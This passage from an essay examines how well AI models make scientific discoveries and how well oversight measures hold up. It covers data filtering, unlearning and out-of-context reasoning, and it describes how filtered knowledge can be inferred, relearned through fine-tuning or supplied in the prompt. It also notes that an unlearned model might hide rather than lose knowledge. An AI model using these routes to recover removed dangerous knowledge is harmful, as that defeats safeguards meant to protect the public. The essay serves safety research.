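Still, people's failure to solve a problem has some value as evidence. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 open problems before October's release, and more than nine-tenths remained unsolved. Refuting a strong conjecture also needn't overturn a weaker one. Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97 per cent. He lowered it only to 95 after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

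The assumption matters most where people's safety depends on it. Cryptographers choose a key's length by estimating how long the best known attack would take. If that attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps and the richest attacker can run 2⁸⁰, the margin is a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. A new attack that cuts the exponent by 40 per cent needs about 2⁷⁷ steps, which that attacker could run. The 3SAT algorithms don't threaten such margins because they are faster only on impossibly large inputs. But Anthropic reports that Claude, which had already found programming errors in major cryptographic libraries, can now find mathematical flaws in the cryptographic algorithms themselves. Developers who delete an algorithm from a model's training data and trust that the model won't reinvent it are similarly relying on the algorithm being hard to find.

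One sensible precaution is to plan for an assumption's failure before it happens. In a section called "Line of Succession", Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if their own replacement hypothesis fails. A security team could likewise decide in advance which cipher it would switch to, and how quickly.

A proved lower bound is much better protection because it covers every possible method, whether a person or a machine finds it. Zadeh proved one for spanning trees, showing that for every large enough m, there is a network with m links on which any algorithm that makes no random choices needs more than 1.641m comparisons. Nobody has proved anything comparable for the ciphers that protect bank transfers, so their security margins still depend on the best published attack.

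## Hypotheses in laboratory science, and where they came from

People knew that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct before they understood it. A specialist can usually understand a hypothesis in biology in a minute, but then needs years to find out whether it's true. It's also much harder to establish that nobody had the idea before. In the best-known case, an AI system matched a laboratory's secret result about how bacteria share genes, but people later found that the laboratory had published a large part of the answer.

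### Borrowed tails

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head, or capsid, holds its DNA, and its tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Some stretches of DNA in bacteria use phages to travel from cell to cell. José Penadés and Tiago Costa's teams at Imperial College London study one family of these, called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These elements make their own heads but no tails. The puzzle was how they had spread to so many distantly related species.

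Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages. Each kind of tail lets a cf-PICI enter different bacteria, so one that can use several kinds can get into several species.

By 2024 the researchers had this result but had withheld it because a patent was pending. Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents built on the Gemini language model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Two days later it returned five hypotheses. The top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which widens the cf-PICIs' range of hosts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts that Penadés first suspected someone had broken into his computer and emailed Google to check.

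Accounts differ on how much help the system had. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, write that it had "only minimal background information". According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), it had the research question, the study's introduction and its reference list. The material included a paper that Penadés's group had published in January 2023, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023). The title itself is a substantial hint, and the paper showed that cf-PICIs make everything they need except tails and that they occur on both sides of one of the main divisions among bacteria.

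At the time, the group thought that an element could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. So the system had to get from the idea that these elements steal tails to the idea that they steal many kinds of tails, and it may have done so by overlooking a restriction that the group believed in. In an article reprinted in Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025), Penadés says that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together.

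The researchers had reasoned the same way. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, 2025) reports that they started from their earlier finding that cf-PICIs live in many host species, and guessed that cf-PICI heads could join onto tails from phages other than the usual helper.

The popular comparison, two days for Co-Scientist against most of a decade for the researchers, is rather misleading because much of that decade went into producing the 2023 paper, which the system received at the start. After the paper came out, the group needed at most about two years to reach its result, including the time for experiments, which Co-Scientist did not do.

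The step still wasn't trivial. Penadés's team tried other AI systems on the market, and none found the answer. Some missed it even when given the paper that described it. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the system's top five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing whom Horizons interviewed, wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but called the study "more of a showcase paper".

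The hypothesis was *made of known parts* and also *resembled known work*, since anyone looking for the most similar earlier work would have found the 2023 paper. The small difference between the two was the whole discovery, but a reader who found that paper could easily have dismissed the hypothesis as old.

It's less clear whether the idea was *already available*. Somebody who knew the answer wrote the question and chose the references, and in Gowers's terms each choice is a hint worth some number of bits. It would help to run a fairly cheap experiment in which twenty microbiologists from other laboratories get the same packet, and to count how many rank the borrowed-tails hypothesis first. If fifteen did, the system gave the group little more than it could have got from an afternoon's conversation with a colleague.

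### Tests where nobody had the answer

*Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper on 19 May 2026. Nature Asia lists it alongside a paper from the same day on a similar system, Robin, and notes that both teams want a scientist to stay involved throughout. The newer tests in the Co-Scientist paper are better than the phage case in one way, because the answers didn't exist yet and so couldn't have been leaked.

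Most of the hypotheses concern acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues gave their AI system a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs, and asked which drugs might have a second use. Oncologists reviewed thirty of its top candidates for leukaemia and picked five, three of which made leukaemia cells less viable in the laboratory. One of the three, binimetinib, had already been tested in leukaemia patients, with limited effect, but the system proposed it for a different group of patients.

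The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no published laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. In the most sensitive of four leukaemia cell lines, 10 nanomolar halved the cells' viability, compared with 180 nanomolar in a non-leukaemia line, so some doses might harm the cancer and spare other cells. But two of the other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than the non-leukaemia line. The idea also wasn't entirely new. Researchers had already targeted the same protein in leukaemia with other compounds, and Co-Scientist's own review rated the suggestion as only moderately novel.

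The result most favourable to AI concerned liver fibrosis, a scarring disease. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs based on his reading and decades of experience, while Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. One of the two that helped was already approved to treat a cancer. But the comparison covers only five drugs. If two of the five work and it makes no difference who chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30 per cent of the time by chance.

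Gottweis and colleagues also asked the experts who had set 11 research goals to rank the answers of four systems from best to worst. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The same experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, judging novelty by whether they personally knew of anything similar in print.

So the system probably produces some useful hypotheses that nobody had tested. These results are only weak evidence about how far its ideas are from existing ones. The experts who chose which candidates to test also deserve part of the credit for the successes.

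### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Assessments of AI discoveries can depend heavily on what counts as new. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network that predicts which arrangements of atoms will be stable, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the claim and, in Mossel's summary, objected that a significant portion of the structures were either chemically unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.

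Producing trivial variations in bulk is easy. Neighbouring metals in the periodic table often behave so similarly that one can replace another in a crystal. If a known compound has three positions for metals, and ten metals would fit in each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible formulas. A database search might turn up only one of them, so the other 999 would count as discoveries, while a chemist would see one old compound and a list of substitutions. But a substitution occasionally changes an important property, and a chemist who views the list that way might miss it.

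The company also announced that around 40 new materials had been made with GNoME's help. According to Fanatical Futurist, Robert Palgrave of University College London analysed them and concluded that none was new. This objection is more damaging because 40 materials are few enough to check individually, and the company had good reason to check them. Google DeepMind hasn't given up the larger claim. Kohli (2026), an essay on the company's research, still credits GNoME with "charting new universes of stable materials".

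Many of the crystals, then, seem to resemble known work, and the people who built the system didn't notice or didn't think it mattered. An overseer who hoped to recognise outputs by their resemblance to known things would have the same trouble. A formula can be missing from every database and still be obvious to a chemist, and an automatic comparison will then return "no match".

### Facts seen exactly once

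Most of these arguments start from an output and guess where it came from. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training data and measured how many discoveries resulted. This is the most direct test of *limited by training data* in science so far.

They varied the share of monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Monofacts matter because of a method that Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good developed for estimating how much of something remains unseen.

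Suppose a birdwatcher records 20 birds: 8 sparrows, 5 robins, 3 crows, and one each of heron, wren, owl and kingfisher. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of birds recorded, which is 4 ÷ 20, or 20 per cent. The reason is that if we treat each of the 20 records in turn as the last, it is a new species only when it is the heron, wren, owl or kingfisher, which happens 4 times in 20. If every species had been seen at least twice, the estimate would be zero, and the birdwatcher would have good reason to think the list nearly complete.

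Facts in a training set work the same way. If many appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this to explain why language models make things up. A well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches reality, has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as they really have, which is 20 per cent in the birdwatcher's case. They assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so under that assumption almost all of the 20 per cent goes to falsehoods, and a model has practically no chance of discovering anything.

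Uzunoglu and colleagues think this assumption is wrong for science, where some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. They add a "frontier" of candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true given what the data show. Leaving out a small term for sample size, they prove that

chance of a discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error).

With a monofact rate of 20 per cent, perfect calibration and β = 0.5, at most 10 per cent of what the model says can be discoveries. The frontier also determines how many falsehoods accompany each discovery. If every candidate on it has an even chance of being true, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery, and if every candidate has one chance in ten, it produces nine. A matching lower bound falls to zero if the model uses its guesses on statements outside the frontier. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has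 a good way to measure α and β for a real field, so an overseer can't use the formula to work out what a particular model might discover.

The experiments are more useful. The team took two open models, from OpenAI and Google, whose knowledge ended in June and August 2024. They trained the models further on materials from a November 2024 snapshot of a public database, then tested them on formulas added between then and September 2025. For each test material, the team gave the model the elements it contained, the properties it should have, and a description of the crystal with the composition hidden, and asked for the exact formula. The training sets were all the same size, but in some every combination of elements appeared more than once, and in others every combination appeared exactly once, making it a monofact.

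For the OpenAI model with 16 tries at each material, the results were:

| Monofacts in the training set | Correct formula | Correct formula without the crystal description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| Half | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| All | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Going from none to all adds about 6.5 percentage points, or nearly a third more discoveries. Almost all the gain comes in the second half, and the first step is hardly bigger than the noise.

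The results were similar in genetics, where the model had to find the single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would give it a specified level of activity in three kinds of cell. The team also checked whether variety in the training data, rather than monofacts, explained the increase in discoveries. They kept 5,000 different element combinations in every training set of 10,000 examples and changed only how many appeared once, and discoveries still rose. The effect disappeared when they trained the model on the same data three or five times instead of once, which fits the theory, because repetition makes a model badly calibrated. False answers rose along with discoveries when the test materials came from the same snapshot as the training data.

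It is unclear how much of this is discovery in the ordinary sense. Knowing that a substance contains only hydrogen and oxygen narrows it down to water, hydrogen peroxide and not much else, which makes it much more likely that one of sixteen guesses will be right. A date in a database also doesn't prove that nobody had described the material earlier, although the team found that the test materials were markedly less predictable for the original models than the training materials were, so those models probably hadn't been trained on them. On the other hand, the scoring gave no credit for a different material that would have worked equally well.

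Even so, about 72 per cent of the test materials used combinations of elements that appeared nowhere in the added training data, and the models got a fair number of materials exactly right. The claim that models are limited by their training data is therefore false here if it means that a model can't produce an answer that people left out of the data. A weaker version of the claim holds, because the data people chose affected how often the model found something new. For instance, training on genetics alone did little to improve its performance in chemistry.

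### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to reach

Co-Scientist reached a hypothesis that a human team had also reached. A system that looks for ideas people would miss is more worrying for oversight. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes one. It was built for research on language models, not laboratory work, but the method isn't specific to that field.

The team broke 16,068 papers into short statements of technique and grouped these into 273 recurring ideas. Choosing three at a time gives 3,353,896 combinations, few enough for a computer to score every one. Each combination gets two scores:

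- Coherence is how plausible it would be to find the three ideas in one paper, judging by which ideas have appeared together before.
- Availability is how close the combination is to what existing researchers work on. A model compares it with the past output of 39,791 authors and takes the median of the closest few, so that one unusually versatile person doesn't make an idea look available to everybody.

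The system then looks for combinations with high coherence and low availability, giving coherence 30 per cent of the weight and unavailability 70 per cent. A combination that is one standard deviation above average for coherence and two above average for unavailability scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. A language model writes up the highest-scoring combinations as short proposals.

The system is designed to build every output from known parts, so the recombination claim is as true of it as it could be of anything. It is also designed to find things that the relevant experts wouldn't think of, which shows fairly clearly that outputs made of known parts need not be predictable.

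Artiles and colleagues compared the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose combinations from the same list of ideas. The system's proposals were more varied, and human judges rated them about as highly as those of the better model. Language models asked for novel ideas tend to return to fashionable ones, which supports the sceptics' view of how these models behave on their own, but a fairly simple search around the model was enough to counter this tendency.

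Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt everything using only papers from before 2025, then checked whether the combinations the system selected appeared in papers from 2025. By selecting less than 1 per cent of the possible combinations, it found those that did appear at 35.9 times the rate of chance. For strictly new combinations, which are the relevant ones for originality, the best figure was much smaller, at 3.24 times chance. The test counts only ideas that some researcher published within a year, so it can't assess ideas that people wouldn't have reached, which someone would have to try out.

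Google DeepMind, which builds such agents, describes the same trade-off between discoveries and falsehoods. Tuning an agent for caution makes it drift towards what is already known, while tuning it for originality makes it more likely to go wrong. In a laboratory, testing each false hypothesis costs money.

### Easy to read and slow to check

In mathematics, a computer can check a finished formal proof in hours or days. Laboratory experiments are often slower because cells need time to grow and reactions need time to run, and they are prone to the false positives that Avestimehr and colleagues describe. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and an experiment confirms 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones. It will confirm 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones. Repeating the experiment on those 88 will leave 32 true and about two false.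 But if each experiment takes three months, a laboratory running one at a time will need 250 years for the first round and 22 for the second.

This also makes it slow to test whether an AI system can produce ideas of its own. In February 2026, mathematicians ran a contest called First Proof with ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished, so that no model could have read them. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six in a week. The equivalent in biology is an unpublished experimental result like Penadés's, which took years of laboratory work to produce and provided one test question.

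Earlier hypotheses are also hard to find in the literature. Nobody tracks the thousands of small guesses biologists make every year the way specialists track a famous conjecture. A guess may appear in the discussion section of a paper on another topic, in a patent application or in a failed grant proposal. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall. It also has little access to failed experiments, because people rarely publish them, so such a system can classify a hypothesis as new even if several laboratories have already tested it and found nothing.

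A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new, whoever does the searching. Mossel asks for public training data, which IBM's Granite models already have. Mossel also suggests comparing a model's performance on old knowledge with its performance on knowledge that appeared after its training, which is close to what Uzunoglu and colleagues did with their crystals. Neither measure would have settled the phage case, where the question was how much a published clue contributes to an unpublished answer.

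*Readable by experts* is closer to true here than it was for the Riemann proof. Penadés understood the top hypothesis as soon as he read it, but he knew it was right only because his colleagues had already done the experiments. Experts can judge an untested hypothesis only by how plausible it sounds, which can mislead them, as it did when Peltz chose two drugs for liver fibrosis.

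## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

An expert can judge whether a dangerous idea is sound only after the model has written it down, so some developers try to keep the necessary knowledge out of the model. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before training starts. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it stops giving correct answers on the subject.

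Both methods rely on the model being *limited by training data*. That assumption has already failed as a general rule, both in mathematics and in the crystal experiments of Uzunoglu and colleagues. But removal can still stop a model from helping with a biological weapon if the model can't work out the missing facts from the remaining data. That depends on the facts and on how well the model reasons.

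### How well filtering works

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. To avoid handling dangerous material, the team used a proxy for dangerous knowledge, testing the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

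The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of suspicious terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then determines which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

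It was hard to measure what the models knew, because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the original questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

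The team then tried fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen texts. Developers can't prevent this once they have published a model's weights, and safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of related biology text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much in absolute terms. They expect finding good data to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

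Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well when given the passage, and a chatbot with web search routinely finds such passages. The researchers argue that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model would provide little extra help. A second safeguard, which scrambles how the model processes a subject, stopped it from using the passages. Combining this safeguard with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

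A filter that removes whole documents also misses material inside the documents it keeps. GPT-2 learned basic French from quotations in a few of the English documents it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to remove individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about a 30th. One filtered model told a user that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

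The filtered models lost only a little of their ordinary biology knowledge. They could also still tell medical questions from other questions, so Rathi and Radford could train them to refuse the medical ones. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. This is encouraging for developers, because one might have expected larger models to learn more from whatever the filter missed.

These successes all involve removing knowledge. Filtering out toxic language has worked much less well, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise facts to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

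Most leading developers do some filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for later. The filtering it describes is much less careful than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

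### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning takes much less computation, because the developer can start from a finished model. But it has to remove something the model has already learned, and a removed fact can be deduced from related facts that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can infer that Wyatt is her child.

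Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody could deduce it from the facts that remain. To test for this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Deeply unlearning a fact means blocking every way to deduce it, and each way can usually be blocked by removing any one of several facts. For more than half of the facts, the team found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts whose removal would be enough.

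They scored each unlearning method by how much of the nearest such set it removed. A method that removes three facts from a set of four scores 75 per cent, but the target fact may still be deducible through the fourth. The team tried four methods on four models. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage, but they either left it deducible or destroyed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. These are old models, and the larger ones did better, so the exact figures have probably changed.

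Reconstruction from related knowledge remains a problem, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that two standard unlearning benchmarks still don't test for it. Models that reason in writing before they answer add a new difficulty. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a common method removed the correct final answer but left hints of it in the reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines the goal as removing the information's influence from both the reasoning and the answer.

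Unlearning is also easier to reverse than filtering the training data. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, the unlearned one regained its medical ability with a thirteenth of the further training needed by the one whose training data had medical words and phrases removed from the start.

### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave indirect evidence of it throughout the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact from such evidence. They chose five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and replaced each name with a code such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from each coded city to named places at least 2,000 kilometres away.

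One distance narrows the hidden city's location to a circle. A second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. No single training example contained enough information to locate the city, but when the team asked for the name of a coded city, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. A model that knew only which five cities were in use would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The team didn't let the models reason in writing, and none of the distances were in the prompt.

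In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases like this, where a model reaches a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that doesn't appear in its prompt or written output. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 at this on all four tasks the team gave both models.

This is much easier than deducing how to make a weapon. Each hidden city had about 5,000 tidy, relevant examples, whereas evidence in real training data is scattered among unrelated text. The models also already knew Paris well and only had to connect it to a code. If someone had deleted Paris from the original training data, the models might have worked out a location but would have had no name to give it. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time could do anything like this in safety-relevant cases.

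Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the city experiment on a model from 2026, but later work suggests that the ability is fairly general. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews experiments in which models could describe behaviour they had picked up in training without being told about it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the mechanism that lets a model draw correct conclusions from new facts also makes it invent false ones. If so, a model that guesses at removed knowledge will often be wrong, and a user who lacks the knowledge can't easily tell when.

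According to Evans's slides, *out of context tutorial*, models can guess facts that people exclude from their training if out-of-context reasoning is strong. If it is weak and stays weak, models are limited by human knowledge and by the reasoning they do in writing. Written reasoning limits them much less than it did in 2024. OpenAI's model reached the unit distance proof through a long chain of thought, so a test in which models had to answer immediately gives developers little reassurance.

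### Reinventing deleted algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) let three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters reason at length. They took 20 well-known computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and used unlearning to suppress one at a time.

To suppress an algorithm, the team asked the model questions about it and rewarded answers that were readable but revealed nothing. Afterwards, 90 to 96 per cent of answers to test questions revealed nothing. The team then set programming problems that required the suppressed algorithm, with a time limit that slower methods would exceed. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm. It could run its code, and after a failed submission it received feedback on the errors from a second copy of the model.

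Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. Recovery closely followed difficulty. Of the 12 algorithms rated easier on a programming site's scale (levels 2 and 3), 11 were recovered by at least one model. No model recovered any of the six harder ones (levels 4 to 7) or either of the remaining two.

The team also tried giving hints, either a general idea of the approach or a full explanation in steps. The average share of successful attempts was:

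| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

So the models could mostly write the program once they had the idea. In Gowers's terms, they lacked the hint, which for the harder algorithms was too long for them to find by themselves. More feedback didn't help them find it. It raised one model's share of successful attempts from 20.5 to 30.1 per cent, but the model recovered the same number of algorithms with or without it.

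Another result supports the suspicion that models mostly remember. When the team blocked four models from writing the algorithm's name, without any unlearning, the models' success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average.

Zhao and colleagues warn that unlearning may not remove everything. A model rewarded for revealing nothing might learn to avoid the subject but keep the knowledge. Some of the successes could therefore come from memory, so the team treats the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what these models could invent. The failures are harder to interpret. Unlearning might have damaged the models or taught them to give up on certain problems, although their success with hints makes this less likely. Some models may also have been too weak from the start. Even with step-by-step hints, the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never managed two of the algorithms.

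We shouldn't apply the figure of 9 in 20 to the strongest models of late 2026, because it comes from small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. By then a larger model had found the idea that settled the spanning tree problem, and there was nothing to delete from its training data because nobody had had the idea before. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices was among the algorithms the small models never recovered without hints, but AlphaTensor, which had no text to remember, had already improved on it in one kind of arithmetic. Another system may therefore find by search an algorithm that a small model can't reinvent by reasoning.

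### Facts a model can and can't work out

Anyone with enough time and talent could derive all these algorithms from the definition of the problem, but some facts can't be derived. Uzunoglu and colleagues borrow a distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary ones, which a model must get from observation. Which of two decimals is larger is a systematic fact. The year a novel came out is arbitrary, so a model can't deduce it, however intelligent it is.

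Much of laboratory science falls between the two. A chemist may know from theory that a reaction should run faster when it's warmer, but usually has to find the best temperature for a particular batch by trying several. Removing such a measurement from the training data gives real protection, because even a cleverer model has nothing to deduce it from. It can guess, but somebody has to test the guess in a laboratory.

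Removing facts that a model could deduce gives protection only to the extent that the model is bad at deducing them. If a task needs four removed facts, and a model works out each one correctly half the time, independently of the others, it gets all four about 6 per cent of the time. A later model that works out each one 90 per cent of the time gets all four about 66 per cent of the time, even though the filter hasn't changed. If the task also needs a fifth fact that can only be learned by measurement, and either model guesses it correctly 1 per cent of the time, the better model's chance of getting all five falls below 1 per cent.

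So there is a case for filtering even if the recombination claim is false. A developer can focus on removing measurements and practical details that nobody could derive, and accept that a model will still be able to work out the general principles. Removal also makes deducible facts harder to get, because a model that has to work them out makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford add that the long reasoning gives automatic monitors more chance to notice what the model is doing.

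The case against relying on removal is that its protection declines without any visible sign. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse in larger models. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed, or from a few more in its prompt. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies training data quality rather than safety, found that large enough models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn from the examples a filter missed.

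Developers could restore some protection by also removing the premises from which a model could infer a dangerous conclusion, but those premises are often ordinary science. This may be why filtering works best on broad domains. Deleting most of medicine removes medical facts along with many of the premises a model could use to infer them. But few developers would want to sell a general model without medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the complete one.

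### What developers would have to measure

If a model trained on filtered data answers a dangerous question correctly, the answer may have been in a document the filter missed, or the model may have worked it out. The developer needs to know which, because a better filter fixes only the first problem.

Historical models suggest a way to check whether text was kept out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained only on text from before a cutoff date, and tests them on 2,344 events from before and after that date. A correct answer about a later event suggests that later text got into the training data. The test is informative only if the model can also recall earlier events, since a model that knows no history would pass it too.

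A developer could do the same with removed knowledge by having experts sort the test questions by whether someone could deduce the answer. Nobody can deduce an arbitrary measurement, so these questions would detect leaks. The likely explanations would then be:

| Removed facts that nobody could deduce | Removed facts that someone could deduce | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | The filter leaked |
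| At chance | Above chance | The model is working facts out |
| At chance | At chance | The removal is holding, or the model is too weak to tell |

Asking the model about equally obscure facts that the developer left in the training data would help with the last row. The sorting is also less certain than it looks in the table, since experts may call a fact undeducible only because no person has deduced it.

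The model should also have every advantage in the test that it will have in use. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had not been trained as assistants, and tested them on single questions, so the results mostly showed what the models remembered rather than what they could derive. A fuller test would allow long reasoning and many attempts, and would grade the reasoning as well as the answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a start toward such a test for unlearning, with questions that cover six kinds of logical inference, including elimination and the substitution of one name for another.

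Finally, a single test at release doesn't show how well filtering will work for the next model. Developers would need to repeat the test with models of several sizes and with different amounts of reasoning. If scores rise on questions whose answers can be deduced but stay at chance on the others, the filter is still keeping out the knowledge it targets, but it protects less because models are getting better at deducing what was removed.

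The cleanest comparison uses two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues released such models with 6.9 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues chose unlearning because retraining without the target algorithms would have cost too much even for their study. A leading developer would have to pay to train a second frontier model. Developers will probably compare pairs of smaller models and extrapolate, but those comparisons can't show whether the trend reverses in larger models.

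## Comparing outputs with what is already known or available

Developers filter training data to limit what a model knows, but overseers also have to judge its outputs, often by comparison. Some ask whether a person could have got the same help without the model, and see little danger if so. Others compare an output with a list of known items, which works if anything dangerous resembles known work. Both groups compare outputs with what people already have, so they have trouble scoring anything outside it.

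### Marginal risk

Overseers need to compare a model's outputs with what is already known or available. The best argument for this baseline is that ordinary public information can help someone do harm, as a chemistry textbook can help a poisoner. If every output that could help someone do harm counted as a hazard, even a model limited to what's in a public library would be hazardous. Restricting that model would inconvenience students without doing much to stop the poisoner.

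Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the remainder marginal risk. It is the additional risk that society faces because of a model, compared with existing technology or some other reference point. They wrote about open models, whose weights anyone can download. If such a model provides biological information that is also on Wikipedia, it only duplicates a risk that was there before. They propose six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

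1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because a model already tuned for the purpose makes such images much easier for an unskilled person to produce than Photoshop did. So a model can add considerable risk even when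 people could already cause the same harm without it.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for such flaws with open models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that with the right tools and access, the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra isn't an open model, and Kapoor and colleagues had said that the risk would change as models improved, but anyone still relying on their 2024 conclusion would be badly out of date.

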